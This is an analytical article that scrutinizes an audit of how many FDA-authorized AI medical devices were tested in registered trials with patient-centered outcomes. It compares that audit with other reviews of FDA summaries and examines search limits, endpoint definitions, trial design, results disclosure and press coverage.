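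A doctor who reads a device's FDA page should be able to get from there to a registered trial, and the audit's design is suited to checking this. The auditors could not make that link for 1,323 devices. But the article's title is about how many devices were "actually tested on patient outcomes", and an accurate count of those depends heavily on whether the search found most of the relevant trials. The auditors also describe 1,323 devices "with no registered trials at all", when they have shown only that they found no link. They mention that they missed trials registered after their cutoff, but they don't mention trials that began after a device's clearance and before the cutoff, which may be the biggest gap.

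Dividing the number of devices found by the share of such devices that the search can find estimates the total, including those it missed. If the search finds half of the devices with an outcome trial, the three it found would mean there are six in total. The table shows the same calculation for the 34 devices with any linked trial.

| Share that the search finds | Devices with an outcome trial | Devices with any registered trial |
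|---|---:|---:|
| All | 3 (0.2%) | 34 (2.5%) |
| Half | 6 (0.4%) | 68 (5.0%) |
| A quarter | 12 (0.9%) | 136 (10.0%) |
| A tenth | 30 (2.2%) | 340 (25.1%) |

Even if the search found only one in ten of the registered trials with a patient-centered primary endpoint, only about one device in 45 would have such a trial. For the true share to reach 5% of devices, the search would have to have found fewer than one in 20. The claim that hardly any devices have a registered trial of any kind is less certain, because if the search found only a tenth of those trials, a quarter of all devices would have one. The search may be worse at finding outcome trials than accuracy studies, because outcome trials probably begin after clearance more often.

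The studies of NCT matching don't show which row is right, because they start from a trial that someone has already found. A fairer test is to take FDA-authorized devices with well-known outcome trials and check how many of them the search would find. Chance also matters with counts this small. If ten devices had outcome trials and the search had an even chance of finding each one, it would still find three or fewer about one time in six.

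## What the audit counted as prospective and as patient-centered

Abulibdeh and colleagues traced 34 devices to registered trials, then sorted the trials by design and by primary endpoint, the main result each trial was designed to measure. The figure of three comes from sorting them by endpoint.

### Two meanings of "prospective"

"Prospective" can describe when researchers register a study or how they collect its data. Researchers register a study prospectively if they post its plan on a public registry before the first participant enrolls. This makes it harder to hide a disappointing study or quietly change what it measures. DiMe's *Supplementary Table 2. Checklist of Evidence Quality Criteria for Digital Health Interventions* recommends prospective registration for trials of digital health products.

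In a prospective study, researchers collect new data. *1,357 Devices Cleared, 3 Tested* (Ashoo, 2026), a physician's newsletter article about the audit, describes this as running the model on new patients before anyone knows their outcomes.

A study can be registered prospectively without having a prospective design, or the reverse. For example, if a company registers a study in March and then runs its software in April on scans from 2019, the registration is prospective but the design is retrospective. A study that a hospital registers in June, after enrolling patients since January, has a prospective design but late registration.

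The auditors accepted trials that were linked to a device and "prospectively registered on ClinicalTrials.gov". Their abstract, however, describes the 34 devices as linked to "registered prospective trials", which sounds like a statement about the trials' design rather than their registration. Their table of trial characteristics classes 30 of the trials as prospective and four as retrospective, so the abstract probably should have said "prospectively registered trials".

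Counting only the 30 prospective trials instead of all 34 would lower the share of devices with a prospective trial only from 2.5% to 2.2%. The change could matter more in radiology, which has just three linked trials. The auditors write that fewer than 1% of radiology devices have prospective trials, but they don't report the specialties of the four retrospective trials. At least one of radiology's three trials may be retrospective, since makers of imaging software often test it on stored scans.

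It is also unclear whether the auditors checked when each trial was registered. They don't mention comparing the registration date with the start date in each record, and their description of the trial dataset includes neither date. If they skipped this check, some of the 34 trials may have been registered after they started, and the rule the auditors actually applied was that a trial had to have an NCT number.

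### Where the 62% comes from

Abulibdeh and colleagues state only in the abstract that 62% of the 34 studies, or about 21, were observational. The table of trial characteristics has rows for prospective, retrospective, hybrid and unknown designs, but none for observational studies. The auditors' dataset has a column for study design, which may show how they got the number.

An observational study, in which nobody is assigned to receive the device, can be prospective, for example if a hospital runs new software in the background on each day's scans. The two labels describe different aspects of a study, which *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* tabulates separately as study type and data collection.

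The abstract and the table can both be right. If 30 of the 34 trials are prospective and 21 are observational, at least 17 must be both. The 13 trials that were not observational presumably assigned participants to an intervention, and any randomized trials must be among them.

The auditors' 62% refers to observational designs, but it is easy to misread because the same sentence goes on to mention small and homogenous cohorts, limited subgroup analyses and the exclusion of vulnerable people. One of AuntMinnie's summary points omits the observational designs and gives 62% as the share of studies that used small, homogenous groups and often excluded vulnerable patients. The auditors' table has separate figures for sample size and subgroup analyses, and neither is 62%.

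### The endpoint rules

The auditors put each trial into one of three categories according to its primary endpoint. They say they defined patient-centered outcomes in advance.

| Category | Primary endpoints that belong in it | Trials |
|---|---|---:|
| Patient-centered | Death; major illness, such as a stroke, heart attack or serious adverse event; hospitalization or readmission; validated quality-of-life scores; ability to function, such as disability scores or return to work; symptoms that affect daily life | 3 (8.8%) |
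| Process | Workflow efficiency; length of stay with no direct link to clinical events | 3 (8.8%) |
| Surrogate | Diagnostic accuracy; technical performance; physiological measurements with no link to clinical outcomes; specimen collection | 28 (82.4%) |

A validated quality-of-life score comes from a questionnaire that researchers have already tested, such as the SF-36 or EQ-5D.

The audit defines surrogates more broadly than usual. In drug research, a surrogate is typically a biological measure, such as blood pressure, that tends to predict illness. The auditors also count diagnostic accuracy, which is a property of the software rather than the patient, and they don't report how many of the 28 trials measured it. Ashoo writes that 82% of the devices used diagnostic accuracy as their primary outcome, but that figure is the share of the 34 linked trials that used any surrogate.

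The patient-centered category is also fairly broad, because it includes serious adverse events. For example, a trial of a heart sensor worn on the skin would seem to qualify if its primary endpoint were the number of serious skin injuries, although it would test whether the sensor is harmful and not whether it makes anyone healthier. But the auditors also require that the endpoint directly reflect "tangible benefit" to survival, safety, well-being or ability to function, so a reviewer could decide this case either way.

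### Four invented trials

These four imaginary trials show how the rules work.

| Trial | Primary endpoint | Secondary endpoint | Category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software checks the chest X-rays of 600 emergency patients for a collapsed lung | Agreement with expert radiologists | None | Surrogate |
| Thirty hospitals draw lots to decide which will use an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a trial of 20,000 patients | Time until patients get antibiotics | Survival at 30 days | Process |
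| Eighty people with heart failure wear an AI monitor, with no comparison group | Hospitalizations within six months | None | Patient-centered |
| A program adjusts blood pressure medication for half of 500 patients, chosen by chance | Blood pressure at six months | Quality of life | Probably surrogate |

The sepsis trial would give much stronger evidence about whether its device saves lives than the heart failure trial would about whether its monitor keeps people out of the hospital. The heart failure trial would have no comparison group, so nobody could tell how many of its 80 patients would have been hospitalized without the monitor. But only the heart failure trial would add a device to the auditors' count of three. The endpoint rules cover what a trial measures, not how well it can show what caused the result. The auditors also did not formally score the trials' risk of bias.

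The blood pressure trial is harder to classify. The auditors exclude physiological measurements "without linkage to clinical outcomes", and doctors have long known that high blood pressure leads to strokes and heart attacks. A reviewer could accept that as a sufficient link, but the more natural reading is that the trial itself has to record strokes or heart attacks, which would make blood pressure a surrogate.

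### The case for counting only primary endpoints

The auditors don't argue for this rule in the article, but there are good reasons for it. Researchers usually choose a trial's size to suit its primary endpoint, so the trial may be far too small to answer other questions. Suppose that 5% of patients die under usual care and that a device would prevent one in five of those deaths. In a trial with 200 patients in each group, we would expect about ten deaths under usual care and eight with the device, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers would need about 13,500 patients in total to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

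A trial can also have many secondary endpoints, which gives researchers many chances of a lucky result. If a device does nothing and a trial tests 20 unrelated endpoints at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear to show an effect. Naming a single main endpoint in advance prevents researchers from later picking whichever result looks best.

However, the rule ignores some informative evidence, such as the survival data from the invented sepsis trial. The auditors don't report how many of the 31 other linked trials had a patient-centered secondary endpoint. Even if all of them did, a looser rule would raise the count from three to 34, or 2.5% of the 1,357 devices, so outcome testing would still be uncommon.

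Some devices arguably don't need an outcome trial. If doctors already know that treating a condition early helps, an accurate test for it will probably help too. This argument is reasonable when a device replaces an older test and leads to the same treatment, but weaker when the device changes how doctors work, as the Viz.ai stroke alerts do, or whom they treat. Shroff (2026), in *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data*, points out that even an accurate algorithm can produce false positives that lead to unnecessary tests.

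### Length of stay

The auditors treat length of stay, the number of days a patient spends in the hospital, in three ways. They used it as one of the "patient-outcome terms" in their search for published studies. Their endpoint rules class it as a process measure unless it is directly linked to clinical events. But their proposals for better evidence list it as a patient-centered outcome, alongside mortality, morbidity and quality of life. A trial that followed this proposal and used length of stay as its primary endpoint could therefore be classed as a process study.

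People disagree about whether length of stay counts as patient-centered. Ashoo tells doctors to ask vendors for patient-centered endpoints and gives shorter stays and faster treatment as examples. Most patients want to go home sooner, but a stay can also be short because the hospital discharged the patient too early or the patient died. The auditors' stricter rule therefore makes sense, though they should have applied it throughout.

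The inconsistency can't have changed the count much. Only three trials had a process endpoint, so even if all three measured length of stay, counting them would raise the number of devices from three to six.

### Which three devices?

The main text does not name the three devices or give their trials' NCT numbers. The supplement's section on trial-level characteristics may identify them. Readers could also take the 34 NCT numbers from the auditors' dataset and compare the trials' primary endpoints on ClinicalTrials.gov.

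The auditors say little about the three trials except that they had "modest sample sizes and limited geographic diversity", and they don't make clear which outcomes the trials measured. The audit's abstract gives mortality, morbidity and readmissions as examples of patient-centered outcomes, while the matching row of its table lists mortality, major morbidity, functional status and quality of life. All three trials may therefore have measured quality of life without any of them measuring deaths.

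Several other counts in the article are also three, including the number of radiology devices with a linked trial and the number of linked trials of devices that guide treatment. The auditors don't report how these groups overlap, so the treatment trials aren't necessarily the ones with patient-centered outcomes.

The audit also uses "devices" and "trials" almost interchangeably, counting 34 of each. The counts match if every device has exactly one trial. But if a company cited the same outcome trial in two applications, the three devices could have only two trials among them. If a device had both an accuracy trial and an outcome trial, the auditors would have had to choose one or combine them, and they don't explain how they would do this.

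It's also uncertain whether all three trials have finished, since the auditors included trials without results. They draw the evidence as a funnel in which patient outcomes come after publication, which suggests that all three have published results, but the endpoint rules don't require publication. The article also doesn't report whether patients in any of the three trials did better.

### Why there is no agreement score

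When several people classify the same items, researchers often calculate how well they agreed. The simplest score is the percentage of items that two reviewers put in the same category. Cohen's kappa adjusts for agreement by chance and equals 1 if they agreed on everything and 0 if they agreed only as often as expected by chance.

Kappa's adjustment for chance agreement matters here because most of the trials fall into one category. Two reviewers who assigned categories at random, but in the same proportions as the final results, would agree on about 69% of the trials. If the actual reviewers agreed on 32 of the 34 trials (94%), kappa would be about 0.8, which is good but less impressive than the raw percentage suggests.

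Abulibdeh and colleagues did not calculate either score because, they explain, the information they extracted was mostly "objective and factual", such as sample size, registration status and endpoint classification. This reasoning suits sample size, which a reviewer only has to copy from the registry. It applies poorly to endpoint classification, because a reviewer has to decide whether an illness is "major", whether a symptom affects daily life and whether a physiological measurement is linked to clinical outcomes. Another reviewer could reasonably classify the invented blood pressure trial differently.

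The auditors had independent reviewers extract the data and settled discrepancies by consensus. If at least two people classified each trial, calculating an agreement score for the 34 trials would have taken minutes. The reviewers also knew who made each device, since they had to record the type of developer.

The audit counted only three trials as patient-centered, so one or two classification decisions could change the total substantially. Moving two borderline trials into that category would have raised the count to five, but the share of all devices would still have been only 0.4%.

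### How the press described the finding

Much of the press coverage and the audit's own title make the finding sound broader than it is. The phrase "actually tested on patient outcomes" doesn't mention the limits of the search or that only primary endpoints counted. A trial like the hypothetical sepsis study tests a device on patient outcomes, but the auditors would have excluded it because those outcomes were not its primary endpoint.

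AuntMinnie reported that most of the tools were not tested on patient outcomes "prior to regulatory clearance". The auditors set no such time limit and would also have counted trials that began after clearance. Their search favored trials that companies had cited when applying to FDA, so many of the 34 probably began before authorization, but the auditors did not compare the dates.

HealthDay (2026) wrote that only three devices "have been evaluated for clinical effectiveness". This is wrong in FDA's sense of "effectiveness", because the list includes some devices with premarket approval, whose makers had to prove them effective. Makers of diagnostic devices could do this without measuring patients' later health, so a device proven effective can still fall outside the three.

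TechTarget's *Less than 1% of FDA-cleared AI devices tested for clinical benefits* (2026) has a better headline, since the endpoint rules roughly identify benefits to patients. But its article repeats the claim that all 34 devices had prospective trials. The least accurate wording is "Only 3 Tested on Patients", in the description of Somewhere on Earth's podcast *AI Medical Devices*. The auditors classed 30 of the linked trials as prospective. Many more than three devices have therefore had trials that collected new data, and most of those trials measured something other than health.

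ASCO AI in Oncology's *FDA-Cleared AI Faces an Evidence Gap* (2026) explains that outcomes such as death and quality of life counted only when they were primary endpoints, and reports how many trials fell into each category. It also notes that the findings do not show the other devices to be unsafe or ineffective. Shroff likewise writes that the lack of outcome data does not establish that the remaining devices are ineffective, but that their benefit often remains unproven.

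## What the 34 linked trials looked like

For each of the 34 linked trials, Abulibdeh and colleagues recorded the endpoints, specialty, size, location and sponsor, which patients were excluded, and whether the results became public.

### Trial rates by specialty

| Specialty | Share with a linked trial | Devices with a linked trial | All devices |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Other | 14.8% | 13 | 88 |
| Neurology | 9.7% | 6 | 62 |
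| Cardiovascular | 9.5% | 12 | 126 |
| Radiology | 0.3% | 3 | 1,059 |
| Anesthesiology | 0% | 0 | 22 |
| All except radiology | 10.4% | 31 | 298 |
| All specialties | 2.5% | 34 | 1,357 |

Radiology accounts for 78% of the devices but only 9% of the linked trials. Outside radiology, about one device in ten has a linked trial, so the overall rate of 2.5% describes neither group well. The overall rate is low mainly because most of the devices are for radiology. If FDA authorized another 500 radiology devices, and one or two had a linked trial, the rate would fall to 1.9% without any specialty testing its devices less.

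The proportions for cardiovascular and neurology devices are both more than 30 times as high as radiology's, though the auditors call them "modestly higher." Part of that gap probably comes from imaging studies that companies did not have to register.

The differences among the other specialties are much less certain, and the auditors advise caution about them. Even if each anesthesiology device had a 10% chance of a linked trial, a group of 22 would have none about one time in ten. The "other" category combines several small specialties that the article does not break down, so one of them could account for most of the 13 trials.

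### Task, size, place and sponsor

Of the 34 trials, 31 tested non-radiology devices, so readers can learn little from them about the radiology products that make up most of the list.

| Characteristic | Trials | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| **Task** | | |
| Diagnosis | 20 | 58.8% |
| Screening | 7 | 20.6% |
| Treatment guidance | 3 | 8.8% |
| Other | 4 | 11.8% |
| **Participants** | | |
| Fewer than 100 | 9 | 26.5% |
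| 100 to 500 | 16 | 47.1% |
| More than 500 | 9 | 26.5% |
| **Place** | | |
| United States only | 23 | 67.6% |
| International | 10 | 29.4% |
| Unknown | 1 | 2.9% |
| **Sponsor** | | |
| Industry | 32 | 94.1% |
| Academic | 1 | 2.9% |
| Partnership | 1 | 2.9% |

Of the 34 trials, 27 were of devices that screen people without symptoms for disease or diagnose patients who may already be ill. This helps explain why so many of the trials measured accuracy.

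Whether a trial is too small depends on the question it is meant to answer, although the auditors treat the trials' size as a weakness. If a company tests a heart monitor on 300 people, 100 of whom have an irregular heartbeat, and the monitor detects 90 of those 100, the 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of true detection rates that fit the result) runs from 83% to 94%. That is precise enough for many purposes, but 300 people would be far too few to show whether the monitor prevents strokes.

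The linked trials are also not especially small for AI research. *Public Disclosure of Results From Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Research in Health Care* (Maru, Kuwatsuru and colleagues, 2025) examined 842 completed ClinicalTrials.gov studies whose records mentioned AI. By its figures, 39% of those studies had 100 participants or fewer, while 26% of the linked trials had fewer than 100.

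The linked trials were very different from that larger group in location and sponsor. Of the studies that Maru and colleagues examined, 73% had no site in the United States. Industry led about 18%, and most came from hospitals and universities. The most likely reason is that the auditors started their search from FDA pages.

The auditors also write that most trials were confined to "single academic centers or highly resourced health systems". Their table doesn't establish this, because it counts countries, not hospitals. The ten international trials presumably had more than one site each. The auditors extracted trial locations, so they may have checked, but the article gives no figures for single-center trials or hospital resources.

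### Who could not take part

Almost all the trials excluded children. Pregnancy was a reason for exclusion in 42% of the cardiovascular trials and 33% of the radiology trials. The auditors report that trials also often excluded people who did not speak English and people with mental impairment, particularly in neurology. Some neurology trials excluded older adults too.

These percentages come from small groups. The 42% is five of 12 trials, and the 33% is one of three. When Sebastián Cajas Ordóñez told AuntMinnie that pregnancy was an exclusion in "a third of radiology trials", he was describing a single trial. In neurology, which had six trials, each trial accounts for 17 percentage points.

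An exclusion matters more when the device is meant for the people excluded. If FDA authorized a heart monitor only for adults, its maker had no obvious reason to enroll children. The auditors see a "fundamental mismatch" between the people in the trials and patients in everyday care, but they don't report how often a trial excluded people for whom FDA had authorized the device, which would be a better measure of the problem.

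The concern about pregnancy seems stronger. The auditors point out that doctors may use heart monitors and imaging devices in obstetric emergencies. Pregnancy raises resting heart rate and blood volume, so an algorithm that works well in other adults could perform differently during pregnancy.

Researchers may exclude people who don't speak English simply because their consent forms are only in English. This should make little difference to a test of software that reads heart rhythms, but it could badly distort a test of software that analyzes speech or memory. Researchers may also exclude people with mental impairment because they doubt that these people can give consent, even though some neurology devices are meant to help such patients.

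The trials' exclusions could be more extensive than the auditors' counts show. The auditors took the criteria from registry records, and the federal rules, in eCFR's *Clinical Trials Registration and Results Information Submission* (2016), require only "a limited list of criteria", so a trial's full protocol may contain others. A trial can also be open to pregnant women but enroll none.

### Results for different groups of patients

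A subgroup analysis checks whether a device works equally well across patient groups, such as women and men. Nine of the 34 trials (26.5%) reported one, 23 did not, and two were unclear. Five trials reported results by sex, four by age, three by race or ethnicity, and none by language. ASCO AI in Oncology says that cancer devices may also need checking across tumor types and stages of disease.

The 26.5% probably understates how often researchers who released results included a subgroup analysis, because it also counts trials with no public results. Twelve devices had results on the registry and twelve had a publication, so between 12 and 24 had at least one of the two. If the nine subgroup analyses all came from those devices, the share with one was between 38% and 75%. Much of the apparent neglect of subgroups may be due to unreleased results or unfinished trials.

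Even the subgroup analyses that exist may not be very informative. Suppose one in ten participants in the invented heart monitor trial belongs to a particular ethnic group. About ten people in that group would have an irregular heartbeat. If the monitor detected nine of them, its detection rate would again be 90%, but the confidence interval would run from 60% to 98%. The company could report that the monitor worked equally well in this group, even though the data would also be compatible with it missing a third of the cases.

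Under the rules on eCFR, companies that must post results for trials completed since January 18, 2017, have to include participants' age and sex, and their race and ethnicity if the trial collected them. Many of the 12 devices with posted results should therefore have a public table showing who was in the trial, even if it gives no accuracy figures for women or Black patients.

### How many trials released their results

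Twelve of the 34 devices (about 35%) had posted results, and 12 had publications. The auditors don't report how many had both, so the number with neither could be anywhere from 10 to 22. Some devices in that group may have papers that the auditors' search missed.

For comparison, *Medical Device Clinical Trials on ClinicalTrials.gov by the Numbers (2026)*, a consultant's analysis (Chen, 2026), found that 13% of all studies registered on ClinicalTrials.gov and 18% of interventional device studies had posted results as of July 2026. These percentages include studies that are still running and many that never have to post results.

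Maru and colleagues looked only at completed AI studies and gave each three years to release its results. They originally based their main percentages on all 842 studies, some of which had finished only recently. In *Correction*, Maru, Kuwatsuru and colleagues (2025) recalculated the percentages using only the 316 studies completed before 2021.

As a third benchmark, FDA (2026) estimated that no results had been submitted for 29.6% of studies that were past their deadline and very likely to fall under the reporting law.

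| Group of studies | Results on the registry | Publication |
|---|---:|---:|
| The 34 linked trials | 35% | 35% |
| All registered studies (Chen) | 13% | Not counted |
| Interventional device studies (Chen) | 18% | Not counted |
| AI studies completed before 2021, within three years (Maru and colleagues) | 7% | 16% |
| FDA-regulated AI studies, within three years (Maru and colleagues) | 24% | 24% |
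| Studies very likely past a legal deadline (FDA) | 70% | Not counted |

The linked trials released results somewhat more often than the studies in the fifth row, which are their closest match. But that row contains only 59 studies, including some completed too recently to have had the full three years, and the auditors set no time limit. The difference could easily be chance. Similar AI research did not release results very often, and the linked trials seem to have done so at least as often.

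### Which results were due

Most of the linked trials probably did not have to report results, so it is probably unfair to judge their 35% against the 70% in the last row. *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* (Califf, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) gives a preliminary FDA estimate that the law covers fewer than 15% of the registered studies that began between January 2017 and January 2023. The exemptions for observational and feasibility studies apply to posting results as well as to registration.

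If the auditors used "observational" the way the registry does, no more than about 13 of the linked trials had to post results, apart from any pediatric studies that FDA had ordered. At the 70% rate, we would expect about nine of those 13 to have done so. Twelve devices had posted results. Some companies may have posted voluntarily, but the total doesn't suggest that companies were hiding results they were required to post.

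That conclusion depends heavily on the label "observational." If the auditors used it more loosely than the registry's definition allows, and all 30 prospective trials had to report, we would expect about 21 to have posted results, so 12 would be a poor record.

A trial could also lack posted results because they weren't due yet. According to eCFR, results are normally due one year after researchers collect the last data for the primary endpoint, but a company testing a device that FDA has not yet authorized can ask for a delay. If a company finished collecting its data in June 2024, filed for a delay in May 2025, and won clearance on September 10, 2025, it would have 30 days, until October 10, to submit results. The National Institutes of Health would then have another 30 days to post them, so they should have been public by the auditors' cutoff on December 5. But a trial that collected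 its last data in January 2025 could meet the normal deadline by submitting in January 2026, and the auditors would have counted it among those without posted results.

Without the completion dates of the 34 trials, a reader can't tell a company that broke the law from one whose study is still enrolling patients. Anyone could look up those dates in the registry, perhaps in an afternoon, and work out which trials were overdue.

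The FDA does pursue some of those who report trial results late. On March 30, 2026, it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers, and it can follow up with formal notices. The two most recent notices went to Duchesnay and Addex in October, according to *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026).

### Are companies hiding the bad results?

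Abulibdeh and colleagues found no public results for many of the linked trials. They conclude that selective reporting "further skews the literature" and that negative or inconclusive findings are rarely made public, but their counts don't show that the missing results are worse than the published ones. They don't report how many of the disclosed results were favorable, and they cite earlier work on bias in medical AI for the claim about negative findings.

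The claim fits these trials rather poorly, though it is plausible in general, and FDA also believes that companies often fail to disclose negative results. The auditors found the trials through FDA pages for devices that the agency went on to authorize or had already authorized. A company usually cites a trial to FDA because the trial supports its case. If an accuracy study had gone badly, the company might have fixed the software and run another study, or dropped the product, and the failed trial would never have entered the audit. So the unpublished results among the 34 may well be mostly good ones that nobody bothered to write up. The more serious selection probably happened earlier, when companies decided which devices and studies to submit to FDA.

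The auditors also point to industry sponsorship as a source of bias, but only two trials fell outside the industry category, so they had almost nothing to compare it with. Maru and colleagues found that industry published 13.7% of its AI studies within three years, about the same as universities (15.1%) and hospitals (12.4%). Califf and colleagues write that academic sponsors lag behind industry in meeting the registry's requirements. That companies ran 32 of the trials isn't evidence that they concealed results, though industry funding may still influence what a trial measures, and a company has little reason to design a study that could make its product look bad.

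The auditors argue that the 34 devices with a linked trial "represent only those companies that opted for transparency" and that weaknesses in even these trials raise concern about blind spots among the other 1,323 devices. But the law probably required registration for some of the 34, and the search may have missed other companies' registered trials.

The two groups also contain very different products. Radiology accounts for 1,056 of the 1,323 unlinked devices (80%) but only three of the 34 linked ones. Comparing the groups would largely mean comparing imaging devices with everything else, so the quality of the linked trials is a poor guide to the evidence behind the unlinked devices.

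Many unlinked devices have certainly had some testing. *Study*, a news report by Hayes (2025), describes research that found clinical performance studies for 505 of 903 AI devices (55.9%) at the time of clearance. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* reports a formal clinical trial for 8.6% of devices, a retrospective analysis for 68.6% and no clinical testing for 22.8%. The auditors suspect that unlinked devices have less prospective evidence on average, which seems likely, but they did not measure this. They could have searched by hand for studies of 100 randomly sampled unlinked devices.

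The suspicion about negative results would be harder to test, but the registry's posted results are a place to start. A company that has to post results must do so whether they are good or bad. *Studies of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Registered on ClinicalTrials.gov* points out that posted results are also structured tables of data without conclusions, which leaves little room for spin. If devices with posted results but no paper had clearly worse results than devices with a paper, that would be evidence of selective publication. Each group has at most 12 devices, so only a very large difference would be convincing. A search covering thousands of registered AI trials would be much more likely to settle the question.

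## What audits of FDA documents found

FDA publishes a summary of the testing behind most AI devices it authorizes. Several research teams have read these summaries for hundreds of devices at a time to learn how companies tested their products. Abulibdeh and colleagues counted a device only if they could link it to a registered trial, whereas a team that reads the summaries can count any study the company describes, registered or not.

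These document reviews mostly found more prospective testing than the audit did, especially in radiology. Their findings also conflict with one another, sometimes about the same devices.

### What each team counted

Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues published the usual benchmark, *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated*, in *Nature Medicine* in August 2024. Among 521 devices authorized from 1995 to 2022, they found prospective validation for 148 and a randomized trial for 22. Another 226 had no published clinical validation data, MedTech Dive reported. Prospective validation meant testing a device on patient data in real time, according to Cosmos' *AI medical devices often aren’t based on real patient data*. Some devices without clinical validation had instead been tested on computer-generated "phantom images."

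*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, published in September 2025, reviews the summaries of 691 devices that FDA authorized between September 29, 1995, and July 27, 2023. The summaries cited prospective data for 49 devices, retrospective data for 252 and both for four. The other 386 did not indicate whether the data were prospective or retrospective. Six devices had a randomized trial, and three had results on patient outcomes.

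In *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025) reviewed 903 devices on FDA's list as of August 31, 2024. They found clinical performance studies for 505 of them. Of those studies, 193 were retrospective, 41 were prospective but not randomized, and 12 were randomized. FDA's public documents didn't give the design of the other 259.

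*FDA Approval of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Devices in Radiology* (Sivakumar, Lue and Kundu, 2025) covered the 723 radiology devices that FDA had authorized between November 1995 and June 2024, of which 717 had documents to read. Of those 717, 33 had prospective testing, 56 had testing with a human in the loop (someone using the device's output), and 208 had clinical testing. The article defines these terms only in its supplement.

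Li, He and colleagues (2026) give the clearest definition of prospective testing in *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. They had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 read 1,227 summaries published up to July 2025 and label a device prospective if its summary mentioned "that data were collected prospectively to assess the device's performance". The share of devices labeled prospective stayed at about 10% throughout the period, while the share of summaries that mentioned testing at more than one site rose from 20% to over 50%. Companies were testing at more sites, or at least reporting it more often.

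Two other reviews are harder to use. One is *Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices*, published by Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues in February 2026. Six reviewers classified the evidence for 1,016 devices as retrospective, prospective or based on a predicate. The paper reports that "fewer than 20%" cited prospective validation, but not the exact number. It also gives two cutoff dates, December 2024 and May 31, 2025.

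The other is a study of cancer devices, *FDA-authorized oncology artificial intelligence and machine learning devices and their clinical evidence*. Biomedical Observer's *Cancer AI Got FDA-Cleared. Now Comes the Evidence Check* (2026) gives its main figures. Of 1,008 AI devices that FDA authorized between January 12, 2021, and September 12, 2025, 149 were specifically for cancer. Companies had tested 113 of the 149 on patient data, 31 with clinicians using the output, and seven prospectively.

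The table uses all the devices in each review as the denominator, including those whose summaries gave no details.

| Study | Authorizations covered | Prospective testing | Randomized trial | Any clinical testing |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues | 1995 to 2022 | 148 of 521 (28.4%) | 22 of 521 (4.2%) | 295 of 521 (56.6%) |
| *Benefit-Risk Reporting* | September 1995 to July 2023 | 53 of 691 (7.7%) | 6 of 691 (0.9%) | Not reported |
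| Sivakumar and colleagues, radiology only | November 1995 to June 2024 | 33 of 717 (4.6%) | Not reported | 208 of 717 (29.0%) |
| Windecker and colleagues | Through August 2024 | 53 of 903 (5.9%) | 12 of 903 (1.3%) | 505 of 903 (55.9%) |
| Loganathan and colleagues | Through December 2024 or May 2025 | Under 20% of 1,016 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Li and colleagues | 1995 to July 2025 | About 120 of 1,227 (10%) | Not reported | About 660 of 1,227 (54%) |
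| Cancer devices (Biomedical Observer) | January 2021 to September 2025 | 7 of 149 (4.7%) | Not reported | 113 of 149 (75.8%) |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues, linked trials | Through December 5, 2025 | 30 of 1,357 (2.2%) | Not reported | Not reported |

### Why the reviews disagree

The biggest disagreement is between the first two rows. Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues found prospective testing for 148 of 521 devices, while the benefit-risk team found it for only 53 of 691. Nearly all of the 521 devices should be among the 691, because the second period contains the first. At least 95 devices must therefore have counted as prospective for the first team but not for the second.

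The counts of randomized trials are also inconsistent. They go from 22 to 6 to 12 as the lists get longer, although adding devices can't remove a trial. The two totals of 53 are sums of different things. One is 49 devices with prospective data plus four with both kinds, and the other is 41 nonrandomized studies plus 12 randomized ones.

Vague summaries probably explain part of this. If a company writes that it tested its software on "200 cases from three hospitals", one reviewer might leave the timing blank, while another might learn from a published article about the study that the hospitals had enrolled new patients. The benefit-risk team took study timing only from the summaries. Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues may have accepted other evidence or read similar wording more generously.

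People can also agree on what happened in a study and still label it differently. Li and colleagues compared their model's answers with an earlier team's labels for 130 devices. In one case, the earlier team had recorded a prospective study, but the model had not. Li and colleagues accepted the model's answer because the company had run its prospective tests on contrived samples, which are prepared for a test rather than taken unaltered from patients. When two regulatory experts on the team labeled the same summaries, they agreed 91% of the time.

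The model's mistakes also affect the estimate more than its high accuracy suggests. In a check of 78 summaries, 82% of its prospective labels and 94% of its other labels were correct. If those rates held for all 1,227 summaries, about 100 of its roughly 120 prospective labels would be correct, but it would have missed about 65 more prospective summaries among the 1,100 it labeled otherwise. The true share would then be nearly 14%. This is only a rough correction because the check was small and deliberately included extra summaries with multi-site studies.

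Some summaries omit information, so the percentages depend on whether those devices are counted. In the benefit-risk study, the 53 devices with prospective data are 7.7% of all 691 devices but 17.4% of the 305 whose summaries gave the timing. The abstract reports the six randomized trials as 1.6%, which counts only the 368 devices with a stated study design. The share of all devices is 0.9%.

The count of 53 devices with prospective data is probably somewhat too low, because the summaries for 386 devices don't state whether their data were prospective. If those devices had prospective data as often as the rest, the total would be about 120. That is probably too high, since a company that has run a prospective study has good reason to mention it.

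The share of devices reported to have had "clinical testing" varies even more, from 29% in radiology to 76% for cancer devices. The cancer study counted tests on patients' stored scans. Radiology devices are often tested on stored scans too, so Sivakumar and colleagues, who classed fewer than a third of them as clinically tested, must have used a narrower definition. Knowing that half or three-quarters of AI devices have had clinical testing is therefore little help in judging whether anyone used them in patients' care.

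### Testing the doctor and the device together

The output of most AI devices is advice for a person, so their effect on patients depends on what that person does with it. A reader study, in which doctors read stored scans with and without the software, can partly test how doctors use the output, and it need not be prospective.

In radiology, only 56 of 717 devices (7.8%) had this kind of testing. Sivakumar and colleagues cite a study of radiologists reading chest X-rays with AI assistance. Strong readers continued to perform well, but weaker readers did not necessarily improve, which could not have been learned from the software's accuracy alone.

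Of the 149 cancer devices, 31 (21%) had been tested with clinicians. The number with clinician testing, prospective testing or both was also 31, so all seven devices with prospective testing must also have been tested with clinicians.

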